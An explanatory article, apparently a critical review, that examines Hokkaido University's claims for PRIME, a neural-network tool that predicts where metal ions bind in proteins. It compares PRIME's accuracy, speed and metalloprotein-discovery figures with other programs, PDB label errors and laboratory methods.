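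Bacteria maintain these concentrations with sensor proteins, which bind a metal and switch genes on or off in response. *The requirement for cobalt in vitamin B12* uses the sensors of *Salmonella* to estimate how available each metal is, and concludes that a protein's metal preferences, relative to those of its competitors in the cell, determine which metal it acquires. Robinson and Glasfeld (2020) write in *Metalation* that cells have extra mechanisms for some pairs of metals, such as iron and manganese.

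PRIME's input describes the protein but not which metals are available in the cell, though it may pick up some of this information indirectly. If most known relatives of an enzyme contain magnesium, a network that uses sequence embeddings can learn to score magnesium highly for that family, even though zinc would bind more tightly. But PRIME is trained on deposited structures, and the metals in them also depend on what was in the laboratory's solutions.

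### A separate network for each ion

In its Japanese press release, Hokkaido University names eight of the metals PRIME covers: zinc, iron, copper, sodium, potassium, calcium, mercury and cadmium. It does not list all 14 ions or say whether iron's two common charge states count as separate ions.

A separate network for each ion can learn that ion's pattern, but several networks may give high scores to a site that holds only one metal. For example, the zinc network may fail to reject copper sites if its training data did not include some as negative examples, and the university does not say whether the training data did.

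Scores from different networks are also hard to compare, because each depends on the mix of examples in that network's training data. For a well-calibrated network:

odds that the metal is there = odds in the training data × strength of the evidence

Suppose the atoms around a probe form a pattern that is eight times as common at real sites as at false ones, for both mercury and zinc. If the mercury network trained on equal numbers of real and false probes, the odds that the site is real are 8 to 1, which gives a score of 0.89. If the zinc network trained on four false probes for every real one, the odds are 2 to 1, which gives a score of 0.67. Mercury gets the higher score even though the evidence for the two metals is equally strong.

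Calibration can reduce this problem. Mechtinger and colleagues converted ZincSight's raw scores into probabilities by fitting a curve to results on known sites, so about 80% of predictions with a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Scores from calibrated networks are still comparable only if the calibration sites resemble those the user wants to examine. Hokkaido University does not say whether Xu and Onoda calibrated PRIME's scores against one another.

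When Park and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on 82 proteins with one metal at a time instead of all seven at once, the share of proteins for which at least one prediction had the right metal in the right place rose from 29% to 51%. But AlphaFold 3's most confident prediction still got both the metal and the place right for only 23% of the proteins, so its confidence was a poor guide to the metal. PRIME's networks may do better, since Xu and Onoda trained them to detect metals, but ranking metals by PRIME's scores relies on the same kind of comparison.

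### MerR, the bacterial mercury sensor

Hokkaido University's evidence that PRIME can rank metals comes from MerR, a protein that controls mercury-resistance genes in bacteria. These genes encode proteins that transport mercury and convert it into other forms. MerR binds to DNA beside the genes and prevents an enzyme from copying them. When mercury binds to MerR, MerR changes shape and partly unwinds the DNA, which allows the enzyme to start copying.

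*Structural Analysis of the Hg(II)-Regulatory Protein Tn501 MerR from Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports the structure of one version of MerR with mercury bound. Three cysteine sulphurs surround the ion in a flat triangle, each about 2.56 Å away. Cysteines 117 and 126 belong to one protein chain and cysteine 82 to the other. Zinc and cadmium usually bind four donor atoms in a tetrahedron. In small designed proteins with three cysteines, they bind a water molecule as the fourth donor. Wang and colleagues think the same may happen in MerR, making zinc and cadmium bind more weakly.

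Experiments confirm the preference for mercury. In the test tube, switching on the genes even partially took at least 100 to 1,000 times as much zinc or cadmium as mercury. In living bacteria, MerR does not respond to zinc and responds only weakly to cadmium.

PRIME also favours mercury over zinc and cadmium at this site, according to Hokkaido University. The comparison is reasonably demanding because all three ions have the same charge and a similar arrangement of outer electrons. *Bacterial MerR family transcription regulators* reports that metal sensors related to MerR generally tolerate such similar ions. A program that recognized only a doubly charged metal near cysteines would have no basis for choosing mercury.

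Still, a random guess among three metals would be mercury one time in three. One protein is too little evidence for the university's conclusion that PRIME can predict metal selectivity. The university does not give the three scores or say whether MerR or its relatives were in the training data. If they were, the mercury network may have reproduced an answer from its training data.

PRIME may also have predicted mercury for a reason other than the one that makes MerR selective. PRIME runs on one chain at a time, so its input contains at most two of the three sulphurs that form the triangle. The mercury network may have responded to the pair of cysteines, since mercury often binds just two sulphurs in a straight line. Or PRIME-seq may have recognized the sequence of a mercury sensor. Either could produce a correct prediction for MerR, but would give less reason to expect one for an unfamiliar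 protein.

PRIME's score does not measure affinity, which is how tightly a metal binds under given conditions. If PRIME gave mercury 0.9 and zinc 0.3, that would not mean that mercury bound three times as tightly. Wang and colleagues could not remove the mercury from MerR even with a hundredfold excess of cyanide, which binds mercury strongly. Using earlier competition experiments with cysteine, they estimated an association constant of about 10⁴⁷. Deposited structures do not include affinity measurements, so when a network is trained to tell recorded sites from other places, a loosely held sodium ion and a mercury ion that is almost impossible to remove both count equally as positive examples.

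Scores might still rise with affinity, and researchers could test this on proteins with measured affinities. MerR is a good starting point because some mutations make it more sensitive to cadmium, although all the mutants still prefer mercury. If PRIME's cadmium score rose for those mutants but stayed below its mercury score, that would be much better evidence that PRIME can predict selectivity.

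### Which metals programs confuse

Park and colleagues provide more systematic evidence by counting how often PrOMet mistook each metal for another. They counted a prediction as correct if it named the right metal and fell within 5 Å of the ion. PrOMet's F1 score was 0.859 for zinc and 0.801 for calcium, compared with 0.343 and 0.193 for M-Ionic. These differences exaggerate PrOMet's advantage in naming metals, because M-Ionic predicts only binding residues, and Park and colleagues had to estimate ion positions from them.

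PrOMet often confused calcium with magnesium, understandably, since both are hard, doubly charged ions that tend to bind oxygen. It also labelled many manganese and iron sites as zinc, which Park and colleagues attribute to the large number of zinc sites in the training data. Copper was also rare in the data, but PrOMet identified it relatively well, probably because copper sites are rich in histidine and cysteine and often have a distinctive, distorted shape.

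Averages can hide these differences. PrOMet's overall F1 for naming metals was 0.743, but its class-balanced F1, which stops common metals from dominating the result, was only 0.401. Giving rare metals more weight during training raised the balanced score only from 0.398 to 0.401. Park and colleagues conclude that the program needs more varied examples of rare metals, and splitting PRIME into separate networks doesn't provide those either.

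Some apparent mistakes may be chemically correct. Park and colleagues grouped their training proteins into 4,166 clusters with at least 95% identical sequences, and found that the metals differed within 473 of them (11%). They give three possible reasons: one metal may have replaced another at the same site, the metals may occupy different sites, or researchers may have labelled the same metal differently. A program can therefore name a metal that the protein really binds and still be marked wrong, though the 11% is not an error rate or a measure of how often metals are interchangeable. The preprint, *Probe-Based Identification of Metal-Binding Sites Using Deep Learning Representations*, mentions this difficulty in its abstract as the "promiscuous binding behavior of metal ions".

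ZincSight learned from zinc sites alone, but it also finds sites that bind other metals. Mechtinger and colleagues tested it on 830 structures containing 1,588 zinc sites. It found 1,551 of them and made 117 other predictions, 61 of them at copper sites and 16 at iron sites. In a separate test on 11 kinds of metal ion, with a stricter threshold, it found transition metals of all kinds but only some calcium and magnesium sites, and no sodium or potassium.

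Mechtinger and colleagues conclude that ZincSight detects transition metals in general, not just zinc. Its templates all came from zinc sites, so they contain no information about how copper sites differ. PrOMet's success with copper suggests that a program can learn at least some of the difference. PRIME's zinc network may also detect other transition metals.

Hokkaido University says that the binding positions of zinc, iron and copper differ only slightly, which makes it hard to predict which metal binds. It does not report how often one metal's network responds to another metal's sites. Xu and Onoda could measure this by running all 14 networks on every test protein and counting how often the recorded metal received the highest score.

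### Wrong metals in the archive

A perfect score on such a test would show only that PRIME reproduces the metals identified in deposited structures, and many of those identifications are doubtful. In *High-throughput PIXE as an essential quantitative assay for accurate metalloprotein structural analysis*, Grime, Zeldin and colleagues checked 30 proteins by firing protons at samples left over from the original work, which makes each element give off X-rays of characteristic energies. They report that over half of the metals were misidentified in the deposited structures. However, that figure appears to combine 8 proteins whose results contradicted the structure with 9 whose samples contained additional metals.

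Snell and colleagues extended the work to 70 more structures. In 35 of them (50%), the recorded metal did not match the sample. In another 32 (46%), the sample contained metals missing from the structure. The structure and sample agreed in the other 3 (4%).

Snell and colleagues' study is strong evidence that researchers often assign metals without checking them, but its 96% figure is not a reliable error rate for the whole PDB. They measured the proteins before adding the solutions used to grow crystals, and a metal in those solutions could account for 31 of the 67 discrepancies. Many samples also contained nickel, presumably left over from purification. In 14 of the 35 inconsistent cases, the structure listed only sodium or magnesium, which the proton measurements could not detect.

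Sequence similarity can lead researchers to assign the wrong metal to a protein. For example, researchers identified a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium as an iron-dependent regulator because its sequence resembled those of known ones, and they initially placed iron in its structure. Later measurements found three zinc atoms per protein and no iron. A prediction program trained on the original structure would have learned to repeat the mistake, and a test against that structure would have counted the wrong prediction as correct. Using a separate network for each metal doesn't prevent this, because the wrong label gives the iron network a false example and deprives the zinc network of a real one.

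### Tools for checking metals, and the 2026 revision

*CheckMyMetal* checks whether a recorded metal suits its surroundings. It examines the donor elements, the geometry, any gaps where a donor should be, and how well the ion fits the experimental data. It rates each result as acceptable, borderline or dubious, and suggests other metals where appropriate. *CheckMyMetal (CMM)* describes a newer version that handles cryo-EM structures as well as crystal structures.

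One of its checks adds up the bond valences, which are estimates of how much each bond contributes to balancing the ion's charge. Chemists commonly calculate them like this:

bond valence = exp((r₀ − r) ÷ 0.37)

Here r is the measured bond length in Å, and r₀ is a reference length for that pair of elements. For zinc, r₀ is about 2.09 Å with sulphur, 1.77 Å with nitrogen and 1.70 Å with oxygen. The two sulphurs in MetE contribute 0.57 each, the nitrogen 0.44 and the oxygen 0.31. The total is 1.9, close to zinc's charge of 2. If the ion were calcium, the same distances would give about 4.8, which rules out calcium. Copper would give about 1.7, which is too close to 2 to exclude it. Like the prediction programs, this check has difficulty distinguishing neighbouring transition metals.

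Metric Ion Classification (MIC), released in 2025, uses machine learning instead. The user supplies the position of an ion or water molecule, and MIC predicts its identity from the surrounding atoms. Its developers used it to find many ions in the PDB that are probably mislabelled. MIC could complement PRIME, which predicts the position of a chosen metal. But agreement between them would give only limited support for the metal's identity, since both learn from deposited structures.

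The PDB completed its own revision of metal-containing entries in 2026, and RCSB PDB announced on 24 August that the improved data were available (*Remediation of Metal-containing PDB Entries and CCDs*, 2026). wwPDB, the international partnership that manages the archive, set out to correct the charges, bonds and standard geometry of larger metal-containing components. For example, it planned to replace badly distorted angles in the reference model of one iron–sulphur cluster, because researchers could copy those angles into new structures. It also added descriptions of how the metals are coordinated, which will help users spot unusual sites.

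The revision was not meant to check which element is present, and most of the doubtful labels described above are in the plain-ion entries that it left unchanged. wwPDB is considering letting depositors record the evidence for a metal's identity. Developers could then train and test programs such as PRIME on sites where someone had measured the metal directly.

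## What "in seconds" measures

PRIME takes an average of 10.7 seconds per protein, according to Hokkaido University, while the structure-based programs that Xu and Onoda timed against it take about 70 to 137 seconds. This makes PRIME 6.5 to 12.8 times as fast, which the university rounds to about ten times.

Hokkaido University is less careful in its English release, where it says PRIME is about ten times faster than "current approaches" without mentioning that the comparison covers only programs that use structure. Programs that use only the sequence can be much faster than PRIME. When Kozlovskii and Popov timed several tools, M-Ionic averaged 0.08 seconds per protein and LMetalSite 0.17. PRIME's 10.7 seconds is about 134 times as long as M-Ionic's average and 63 times as long as LMetalSite's. The hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

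Leaving M-Ionic and LMetalSite out of a speed comparison is reasonable, because they don't predict where the ion sits. But the university names both among the programs that PRIME outperforms in accuracy, so readers of the English release could easily assume that PRIME is also faster than they are.

### What the 10.7 seconds includes

A run time means little without knowing what the program did in that time. Onoda Lab's server, which runs a newer version of PRIME, comes with more detail than the published figure:

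| | Published figure (10.7 seconds) | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Chain or whole protein | The university uses both descriptions | Whole structure |
| Number of ions | Not given | Under a second for one, a few seconds for all 14 |
| Hardware | Not given | Not given |
| Time to predict the structure | Not given | Not included |

The time per chain differs from the time per protein when a protein has several chains. At 10.7 seconds per chain, the four chains of the potassium channel KcsA would take 43 seconds. The difference matters less in a search of AlphaFold models, which usually contain one chain each.

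The number of ions matters more. PRIME has a separate network for each ion, and Hokkaido University says that Xu and Onoda apply PRIME to each ion separately. If 10.7 seconds covers only one ion, a search for all 14 could take up to 150 seconds, longer than the slowest program in the comparison. It might take less, because PRIME may not have to repeat steps such as reading the structure. PRIME would still be faster than Metal3D at finding zinc, the only metal Metal3D was trained on, but it could be slower than a program that looks for many metals at once.

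Protein size and hardware can also change the result. Dürr and colleagues report that Metal3D typically takes 25 seconds for a protein of 250 residues, on a workstation with 20 processors and a GTX 2070 graphics card, which can do many of a neural network's calculations at once. *SuperMetal* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports about 500 seconds for Metal3D on a protein of nearly 2,000 residues. This is 20 times as long for a protein eight times the size, even though the test used an A100, a much more powerful graphics chip. One possible reason is that the test limited each program to a single processor core. PRIME's 10.7 seconds would make it 2.3 times as fast as Metal3D by the first measurement and 47 times as fast by the second, so the size of its lead could depend heavily on which proteins Xu and Onoda chose.

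Averages can also be misleading. Kozlovskii and Popov measured a mean of 45.8 seconds for AllMetal3D, the version of Metal3D that covers several metals, but the standard deviation was 189 seconds. Run times cannot be negative, so a few proteins must have taken far longer than the rest. For example, if 98 proteins out of 100 took 20 seconds and the other two took 1,300, the mean would be 46 seconds and the standard deviation about 180. If the programs timed against PRIME had similarly uneven run times, PRIME's lead on a typical protein could be much smaller than its average lead. Medians would help settle this, but the university's releases do not give them.

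PRIME needs a protein structure as input. Users can quickly download one for many proteins from the Protein Data Bank or the AlphaFold database, but they may have to predict the structure of a newly designed protein. Park and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 took 126 seconds to predict one protein's structure together with its metals. If predicting the structure alone took as long, the total would be 137 seconds with PRIME and 226 seconds with a program that needs 100 seconds to find the metals. PRIME would then be about 1.7 times as fast overall, rather than ten times.

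### The faster version on the server

Onoda Lab says its server typically takes less than a second to search one structure for one ion, and a few seconds for all 14. The server runs the published networks, not smaller ones trained to imitate them (distillation). The lab says only the implementation and the web service are new.

If the published 10.7 seconds covered one ion, the server is more than ten times as fast. If it covered all 14, and "a few seconds" means three to five, the server is two to four times as fast. Some of this gain may come from better hardware. Still, rewriting the code may have sped PRIME up by about as much as its reported lead over other programs. Those programs might also run much faster if rewritten, so the published comparison partly measures how efficiently each team wrote its code.

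The server accepts one structure per submission, of up to 64 MB and 250,000 atoms. It also limits each job to 500 units of work, where one unit is one chain searched for one ion. A user can search 500 chains for a single ion, or 35 chains for all 14. A full search of KcsA's four chains would use 56 units. These limits are generous for individual proteins, but submitting thousands of proteins one at a time would be tedious, and Onoda Lab tells users to run the program themselves for larger jobs.

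They can do so under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. The server's results have a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0) that allows reuse with credit. The server is free, including for companies, and requires no registration. By contrast, when Dürr and colleagues tested MIB2 in 2023, they could not use it for large searches because its code was unavailable and its server blocked simultaneous jobs.

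### Other fast programs

SuperMetal, another program that uses structure, is also fast. It was released three months before the PRIME preprint and takes less than 10 seconds even for proteins of about 2,000 residues, according to Lin and colleagues, who trained and tested it only on zinc.

SuperMetal uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators. During training, Lin and colleagues moved zinc ions away from their known positions by random amounts, and the network learned the direction back. To search a new protein, SuperMetal scatters 100 zinc ions at random and moves them step by step towards likely binding sites. A second network scores the final positions, and SuperMetal discards the low-scoring ones. It then groups ions within 5 Å of each other and places one zinc at the centre of each group.

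SuperMetal scales well because it starts with 100 ions whatever the size of the protein. It also considers individual atoms only near an ion and represents more distant parts of the protein as whole residues. Metal3D has to analyze a separate cube for every residue it searches. SuperMetal's drawback is its wide grouping distance, which would probably cause it to merge the two zinc ions in NDM-1.

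SuperMetal's speed does not seem to make it less accurate. On 350 test structures, Lin and colleagues measured a precision of about 95% at a recall of 88%, compared with about 84% for Metal3D at the same recall. Most of the test structures came from ZincBind, which leaves out zinc ions held by fewer than two residues. That makes high recall easier to achieve, but it helps both programs.

PrOMet is faster still. Park and colleagues timed it at 1.53 seconds on one structure (PDB entry 8Y4U), using an RTX A5000 graphics card. On the same card, AlphaFold 3 took 126 seconds to place seven metals in one run. When they ran it separately for each metal, it took 139.6 seconds per run, or 16 minutes in total. PrOMet was 82 times as fast as the single run and 639 times as fast as the seven separate runs. But AlphaFold 3 also had to predict the protein's structure, which PrOMet needs as input.

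AlphaFold 3 can take even longer in practice because users have to specify how many ions to place, and those who don't know the number may need several runs, each lasting minutes. Lin and colleagues tried it on an enzyme with two zinc ions. When they specified one ion, it found one of the two sites, and when they specified six, it found both but also put four ions in the wrong places.

BiteNetI, which covers 14 ions, takes 16.0 seconds per structure. Constructor University, where Kozlovskii and Popov work, describes it as "roughly ten times faster", compared with separate versions of BiteNetI that are each trained on one ion. Hokkaido University claims the same advantage for PRIME, but based on a different comparison.

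Kozlovskii and Popov found that the shared network was about as accurate as the separate ones, with a mean average precision of 0.545 against 0.541. PRIME's separate networks may therefore add computing time without improving its accuracy, though only a similar test on PRIME could confirm this.

BiteNetI takes 16 seconds mostly because it processes 50 orientations, at about 0.31 seconds each. If it used three, as PRIME does, it would take about one second but might be less accurate.

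The claim that PRIME is ten times faster therefore applies only to the structure-based programs that Xu and Onoda timed. It does not apply to M-Ionic or LMetalSite, or to SuperMetal, which was already about as fast as PRIME's published version.

### Searching 20,000 proteins

Whether a program takes ten seconds or a hundred hardly matters for a single protein. It matters more for a whole organism. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a search might cover 20,000 proteins, one for each gene. On one machine, working through them one after another, the programs would take about this long:

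| Program | Seconds per protein | Time for 20,000 proteins |
|---|---|---|
| M-Ionic | 0.08 | 27 minutes |
| LMetalSite | 0.17 | 57 minutes |
| PrOMet | 1.53 | 8.5 hours |
| PRIME, server version, all 14 ions | 4 (assumed) | 22 hours |
| PRIME, if 10.7 seconds covers all 14 ions | 10.7 | 2.5 days |
| BiteNetI | 16.0 | 3.7 days |
| A typical program in PRIME's comparison | 100 | 23 days |
| AlphaFold 3, seven metals at once | 126 | 29 days |
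| PRIME, if 10.7 seconds covers one ion | 150 | 35 days |

These times are only a rough guide because the teams used different hardware and proteins. The figures for PrOMet and AlphaFold 3 each come from a single structure. The structure-based programs other than AlphaFold 3 would also need 20,000 structures before they could start.

The two estimates for the published version of PRIME are 2.5 days and 35 days. At 2.5 days, it would finish almost three weeks sooner than a program that takes 100 seconds per protein. At 35 days, it would finish 12 days later, although it might also search for more metals. The server version largely removes this uncertainty for anyone starting now, since it would finish in 28 hours even at five seconds per protein.

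Hokkaido University overstates the advance when it says PRIME can map metals in whole organisms or large databases on a scale that was "not practical before". Cheng's team had already run MetalNet on all the proteins of four microbes by 2023, although MetalNet predicts binding residues, not ion positions. Slower structure-based programs can also handle large searches if researchers divide the proteins among several machines. With ten machines, the 23-day search would take 2.3 days, slightly less than PRIME would take on one machine at its best published speed.

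## Does PRIME reveal unrecorded metalloproteins?

Xu and Onoda used PRIME to look for unknown metalloproteins in 1,000 families picked at random from Pfam, a database that groups related stretches of protein into families. According to Hokkaido University, PRIME confidently predicted a metal-binding site in about 14.3% of the families, and some of these had no metal binding on record. In the university's English press release, the researchers say they were surprised to find "a large, almost hidden world of metalloproteins".

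The two releases disagree about how large it is. In the Japanese release, 7.9% "of the whole" (全体の) had no recorded metal binding. In the English release, about 14% of the families bind metals according to PRIME, and "nearly 8% of these" had no annotated binding site. Most readers will take that to mean 8% of the 14%:

| | Japanese release | English release |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a predicted site | 143 | about 140 |
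| Of these, without a record | 79 | about 11 |
| Share of predictions without a record | 55% | 8% |

The Japanese figure is probably right. The Japanese wording is explicit, whereas "these" could just about refer to all 1,000 families. Seventy-nine families would also fit the phrase "a large, almost hidden world" better than 11.

Choosing the families at random was a good decision, because the result should hold for Pfam as a whole. Pfam has more than 20,000 families, so 7.9% would be about 1,600 families with a predicted but unrecorded site. Allowing only for sampling error, the number could be between roughly 1,300 and 1,900.

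Hokkaido University says little about how Xu and Onoda ran the screen. It mentions only amino acid sequences, although PRIME normally needs a structure too. They may have used AlphaFold models or PRIME-seq alone, and in the second case the screen didn't check whether the predicted residues could surround an ion. The university also doesn't give the score a prediction needed to count as confident or say which metals PRIME predicted, which matters because 79 zinc sites would be easier to believe than 79 sodium sites.

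### From 79 predictions to 79 discoveries

The screen reveals 79 unknown kinds of metalloprotein only if PRIME's predictions are mostly right, Xu and Onoda searched the databases thoroughly, a missing annotation means nobody knew about the metal, and the metal matters in the living cell.

PRIME's accuracy on known sites is a poor guide to whether the 79 predictions are right, because the 79 exclude families whose predicted site is already on record. This removes correct predictions but almost no false ones, since a site that doesn't exist will rarely have been recorded. False predictions therefore make up a larger share of the 79 than of PRIME's predictions overall.

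The size of this effect depends on how often PRIME predicts a metal site where there is none. Hokkaido University does not report that rate, but PrOMet flagged 26 of 316 proteins with no recorded metal (8.2%). If a third of the 1,000 families bind metals and PRIME flagged the other 667 at the same rate, about 55 of the 79 families it flagged would be false positives and only about 24 would be real.

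This is probably too pessimistic. Park and colleagues traced some of PrOMet's 26 predictions to wrong guesses about where histidine's hydrogen atoms were, but others looked plausible and may be real sites that were empty in the crystal. Maret (2009), in *Metalloproteomics, metalloproteomes, and the annotation of metalloproteins*, explains that biochemists often purify proteins with chemicals such as EDTA, which bind metals strongly and can strip them out. The Protein Data Bank therefore contains many metalloproteins without their metals.

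PRIME is also a different program, and Xu and Onoda may have used a stricter threshold than the 0.8 in Park's test. The outcome changes a great deal with the false-positive rate:

| Share of non-binding families wrongly flagged | False families | Real ones among the 79 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2% (PrOMet's rate) | 55 | 24 |
| 4.1% (if half of PrOMet's 26 were real) | 27 | 52 |
| 1% | 7 | 72 |

If the English release is right that only 11 families had no record, PRIME could have wrongly flagged at most about 11 of the 667, or 1.7%. That reading would mean fewer discoveries but would make PRIME look more reliable.

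Hokkaido University does not name the databases, and a search can easily miss what they contain. In *Metal Binding Biomolecules*, Kew (2025) reports that researchers at a meeting complained of inconsistent annotations, uncertain metal identities and incomplete descriptions in existing datasets. Some records also imply a metal without listing a site. For example, Maret points out that the name "metalloprotease" doesn't specify a metal, though it usually implies zinc. If Xu and Onoda looked only for annotated binding sites, as the English release suggests, they could have counted a family of known metalloproteins as unrecorded.

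It also matters whether earlier predictions count as records. *Systematic structural and functional analysis of metal-binding sites in native proteomes*, a study of the bacterium *E. coli*, lists 1,013 proteins already annotated as metal-binding and 850 that others had only predicted to bind metals. Someone who searched only the annotated list would treat all 850 as new. Many of PRIME's 79 families could also have earlier, untested predictions.

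A family can also lack an annotation even though the scientific literature contains clues to its function. Pfam labels many families as domains of unknown function, or DUFs. Franco Cairo, Corrêa and colleagues (2025) tested a member of one of these, DUF4198, in the laboratory and found that it binds nickel (*Signal-strapping as a protein-sequence search method for the discovery of metalloproteins*). But earlier measurements of gene activity had shown that bacteria switch on DUF4198 genes together with genes for nickel and cobalt transporters. A prediction that such a family binds metal would still be useful, but published evidence would already have hinted at it.

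If one member of a protein family binds a metal, the others may not. Carbonic anhydrases are classic zinc enzymes, but Maret notes that human carbonic anhydrase VIII does not bind zinc, because an arginine has replaced one of the three histidines that would hold it. In DUF4198, 79% of the sequences have the histidine that begins the nickel site. The "seventy-nine families" are therefore those in which at least the sequence that PRIME examined seems to bind a metal.

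### When binding matters

A metalloprotein needs its metal, and PRIME predicts only that a metal can bind. The researchers at Kew's meeting considered this difference fundamental and agreed that showing that a metal binds, particularly under artificial conditions, does not establish that the binding matters to the organism. To establish that, they wanted evidence such as a change in the organism when the binding is lost, measurements of how the metal moves through the cell, or images of where it ends up.

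Some bound metals are almost certainly accidental. *Microbial Metalloproteomics* describes a survey of *Pyrococcus furiosus*, a microbe that lives in very hot water. Researchers separated its proteins and measured the metals in each sample. They found uncharacterized metalloproteins, but also lead and uranium. One uranium-containing protein was ferritin, which normally stores iron. It held only one uranium atom per hundred protein chains, and it is still unclear whether that uranium does anything.

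Other metals matter to proteins that work without them. Biochemists don't usually regard the human enzyme PTP-1B as a zinc protein, but Maret reports that zinc inhibits it at about 15 nanomoles per litre. The effect is easy to overlook because a commercial supplier stores the enzyme with EDTA, which removes the zinc. If PRIME predicted a zinc site in an enzyme like this, the site could be real and biologically important without making the enzyme a metalloprotein in the usual sense.

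Maret separates metalloproteins, which hold their metal tightly enough to keep it during purification, from metal–protein complexes, which may lose it. Predictions from sequence can't readily distinguish the two. Maret concludes that predicting a site is "not an end point but a starting point" for experiments. Maret was writing about older methods that search for known sequence patterns, but PRIME has the same limitation because its scores don't measure how tightly a metal binds.

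### How many proteins need a metal

Hokkaido University estimates that about a third of all proteins are metalloproteins. This estimate is common in the field, but its origin is hard to trace. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, gives it in the entry *Fraction of all proteins that require metal cofactors for function*, citing a 2017 review that cites *Metal Preferences and Metallation* (Foster, Osman and Robinson, 2014). But Foster and colleagues write that metalloenzymes make up almost half of all enzymes. Their 30% figure is the share of metalloenzymes that get their metal through special delivery systems.

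Other publications give figures from a quarter to more than half, largely because they count different things:

| Source | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Maret | About 25% | All proteins |
| Hokkaido University | About a third | All proteins |
| Park and colleagues | Over a third | Structures in the Protein Data Bank that contain a metal |
| Foster and colleagues | Almost half | Enzymes |
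| *Protein metalation in biology* | 47% | Enzymes with an experimental structure |
| Hu and colleagues | More than half | Proteins that bind a metal or an ion such as phosphate or sulphate |

*Recognizing metal and acid radical ion-binding sites by integrating ab initio modeling* (Hu, Dong et al., 2016) gives the highest figure, partly because it includes ions that are not metals. The share of structures that contain a metal is also a weak basis for an estimate, because some of those metals are crystallization artefacts.

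The figures for enzymes are compatible with a third of all proteins needing a metal, but they don't prove it. If enzymes were 40% of an organism's proteins and 47% of them needed a metal, those enzymes would make up 19% of all its proteins. To bring the total to a third, about a quarter of the other proteins would also have to need a metal. Many could, because zinc holds together many proteins that aren't enzymes, including many that bind DNA.

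*E. coli* allows a rough check of the estimate that a third of proteins bind metals. Of its roughly 4,400 proteins, 1,013 (23%) are annotated as metal-binding. Adding the 850 predicted ones raises the share to 42%, if the two lists don't overlap. The estimate falls between these figures, but the range is wide even for one of the best-studied organisms.

PRIME's 14.3% is a share of Pfam families, not of proteins, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure of a third. A Pfam family usually represents one domain (a section of a protein that folds by itself), and many proteins have several. If each domain had an independent 14.3% chance of binding a metal, a protein with two would have a 27% chance of containing at least one site, and a protein with three a 37% chance. Pfam families also vary enormously in size, and a random draw gives a family with a few dozen known members the same weight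 as one with hundreds of thousands. Part of the difference between the two figures could also come from sites that PRIME missed or scored below the threshold.

The number of false discoveries depends only moderately on the uncertain one-third figure, and much more on the false-positive rate. At PrOMet's false-positive rate, PRIME would flag about 62 non-binding families if a quarter of all families bound metals, and about 41 if half did.

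### What laboratory work can settle

Hokkaido University does not describe any laboratory tests of the 79 families. Its individual examples, such as KcsA and MerR, are proteins whose metals were already known. Cheng and colleagues confirmed several of MetalNet's new sites by experiment before publishing.

Researchers can now test thousands of proteins for metal binding at once. In the *E. coli* study, they used a method called Metal-LiP. They broke open the cells, added a chelator, a molecule that binds metal ions and pulls them away from proteins, and then briefly added an enzyme that cuts proteins. When a protein loses its metal, part of it may loosen or change shape, so the enzyme cuts it in different places. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, then detects the altered fragments.

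They found 981 fragments, from 297 proteins, whose response increased with the dose of chelator. Many of the fragments were at or near known metal-binding sites, so Metal-LiP can show roughly where a metal binds as well as which protein binds it. This makes it a natural test for PRIME, which predicts where metals bind.

Metal-LiP produced 225 new candidate metal-binding proteins. The researchers purified five of them (GatZ, AhpC, GrxB, MsrC and TrhO) and confirmed that they bind metal, using a technique that breaks a sample down into atoms and measures the amount of each element. Testing five proteins, about 2% of the candidates, gives little idea of how many of the other 220 bind metal, especially if the researchers picked promising ones.

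A response to the chelator is also indirect evidence. Removing the metal from one protein could change the shape of a second protein attached to it, which would then look like a metal-binder too. Confirming metal binding with purified protein avoids this problem.

METAL-TPP, developed by researchers at Peking University, uses heat instead of a cutting enzyme. A bound metal often makes a protein more resistant to heat, so if a chelator makes the protein unfold at a lower temperature, the protein probably contained a metal. The chelator EDTA made 125 human proteins less stable. Of these, 102 (82%) were already known to bind metals and 23 (18%) were not.

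That 18% isn't good evidence that PRIME's 55% is too high. Human proteins are much better studied than random Pfam families, so fewer of their metals should be missing from the databases. METAL-TPP also detects only a small fraction of metalloproteins. It found 125, but if a quarter of the roughly 20,000 human proteins bound metals, there would be 5,000. It may miss proteins that hold their metal too tightly for the chelator to remove, or that are too scarce to measure.

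The results also depend on the chelator. Zinc-binding proteins were 41% of the proteins that EDTA made less stable, and 86% of the known metal-binding proteins that another chelator, TPEN, affected. Testing PRIME's predictions for calcium or potassium would therefore require a different chelator from testing its zinc predictions. Potassium might require a different method altogether, because cells contain so much of it and most proteins bind it only loosely.

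The Peking researchers followed up on one of the 23 new candidates, GFPT2, an enzyme that helps make a sugar compound that cells attach to proteins. Zinc bound to GFPT2 and inhibited it, and the level of the sugar compound in cells fell. They also determined the crystal structure of the related *E. coli* enzyme and found zinc near where that enzyme binds its starting material. This is the kind of evidence Kew's researchers asked for, because it links a binding site to a change in the cell.

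PRIME's zinc predictions can be compared with a large set of existing measurements. Harvard Medical School's *The Chouchani Lab establishes the human zinc-binding cysteine proteome* describes a survey of more than 58,000 cysteines in human proteins, of which 6,173 bind zinc. Xu and Onoda could run PRIME on the same proteins and check whether it picks out the same cysteines. The cysteines that did not register as zinc-binding would help measure how often PRIME predicts a site that isn't there. The survey can't be used to test sites made only of histidine, aspartate and glutamate.

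### Two families, one by one

Work by Franco Cairo and colleagues shows how much effort it takes to confirm a candidate family. They searched for secreted proteins that begin with histidine once the cell has cut off a short signal sequence during export. The cut exposes a nitrogen at the start of the chain. That nitrogen and one in the histidine's side chain can together bind a metal, whatever the shape of the rest of the protein.

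They then produced a DUF4198 protein in the laboratory and measured how much each metal raised its unfolding temperature. Nickel raised it by 7.0 °C, zinc by 4.6 °C and cobalt by 4.0 °C, while copper had almost no effect. A crystal structure showed the nickel attached to the first histidine and to another histidine at position 18. The nickel was also attached to malonate from the crystallization solution, so the structure doesn't show everything that surrounds the metal in the living bacterium.

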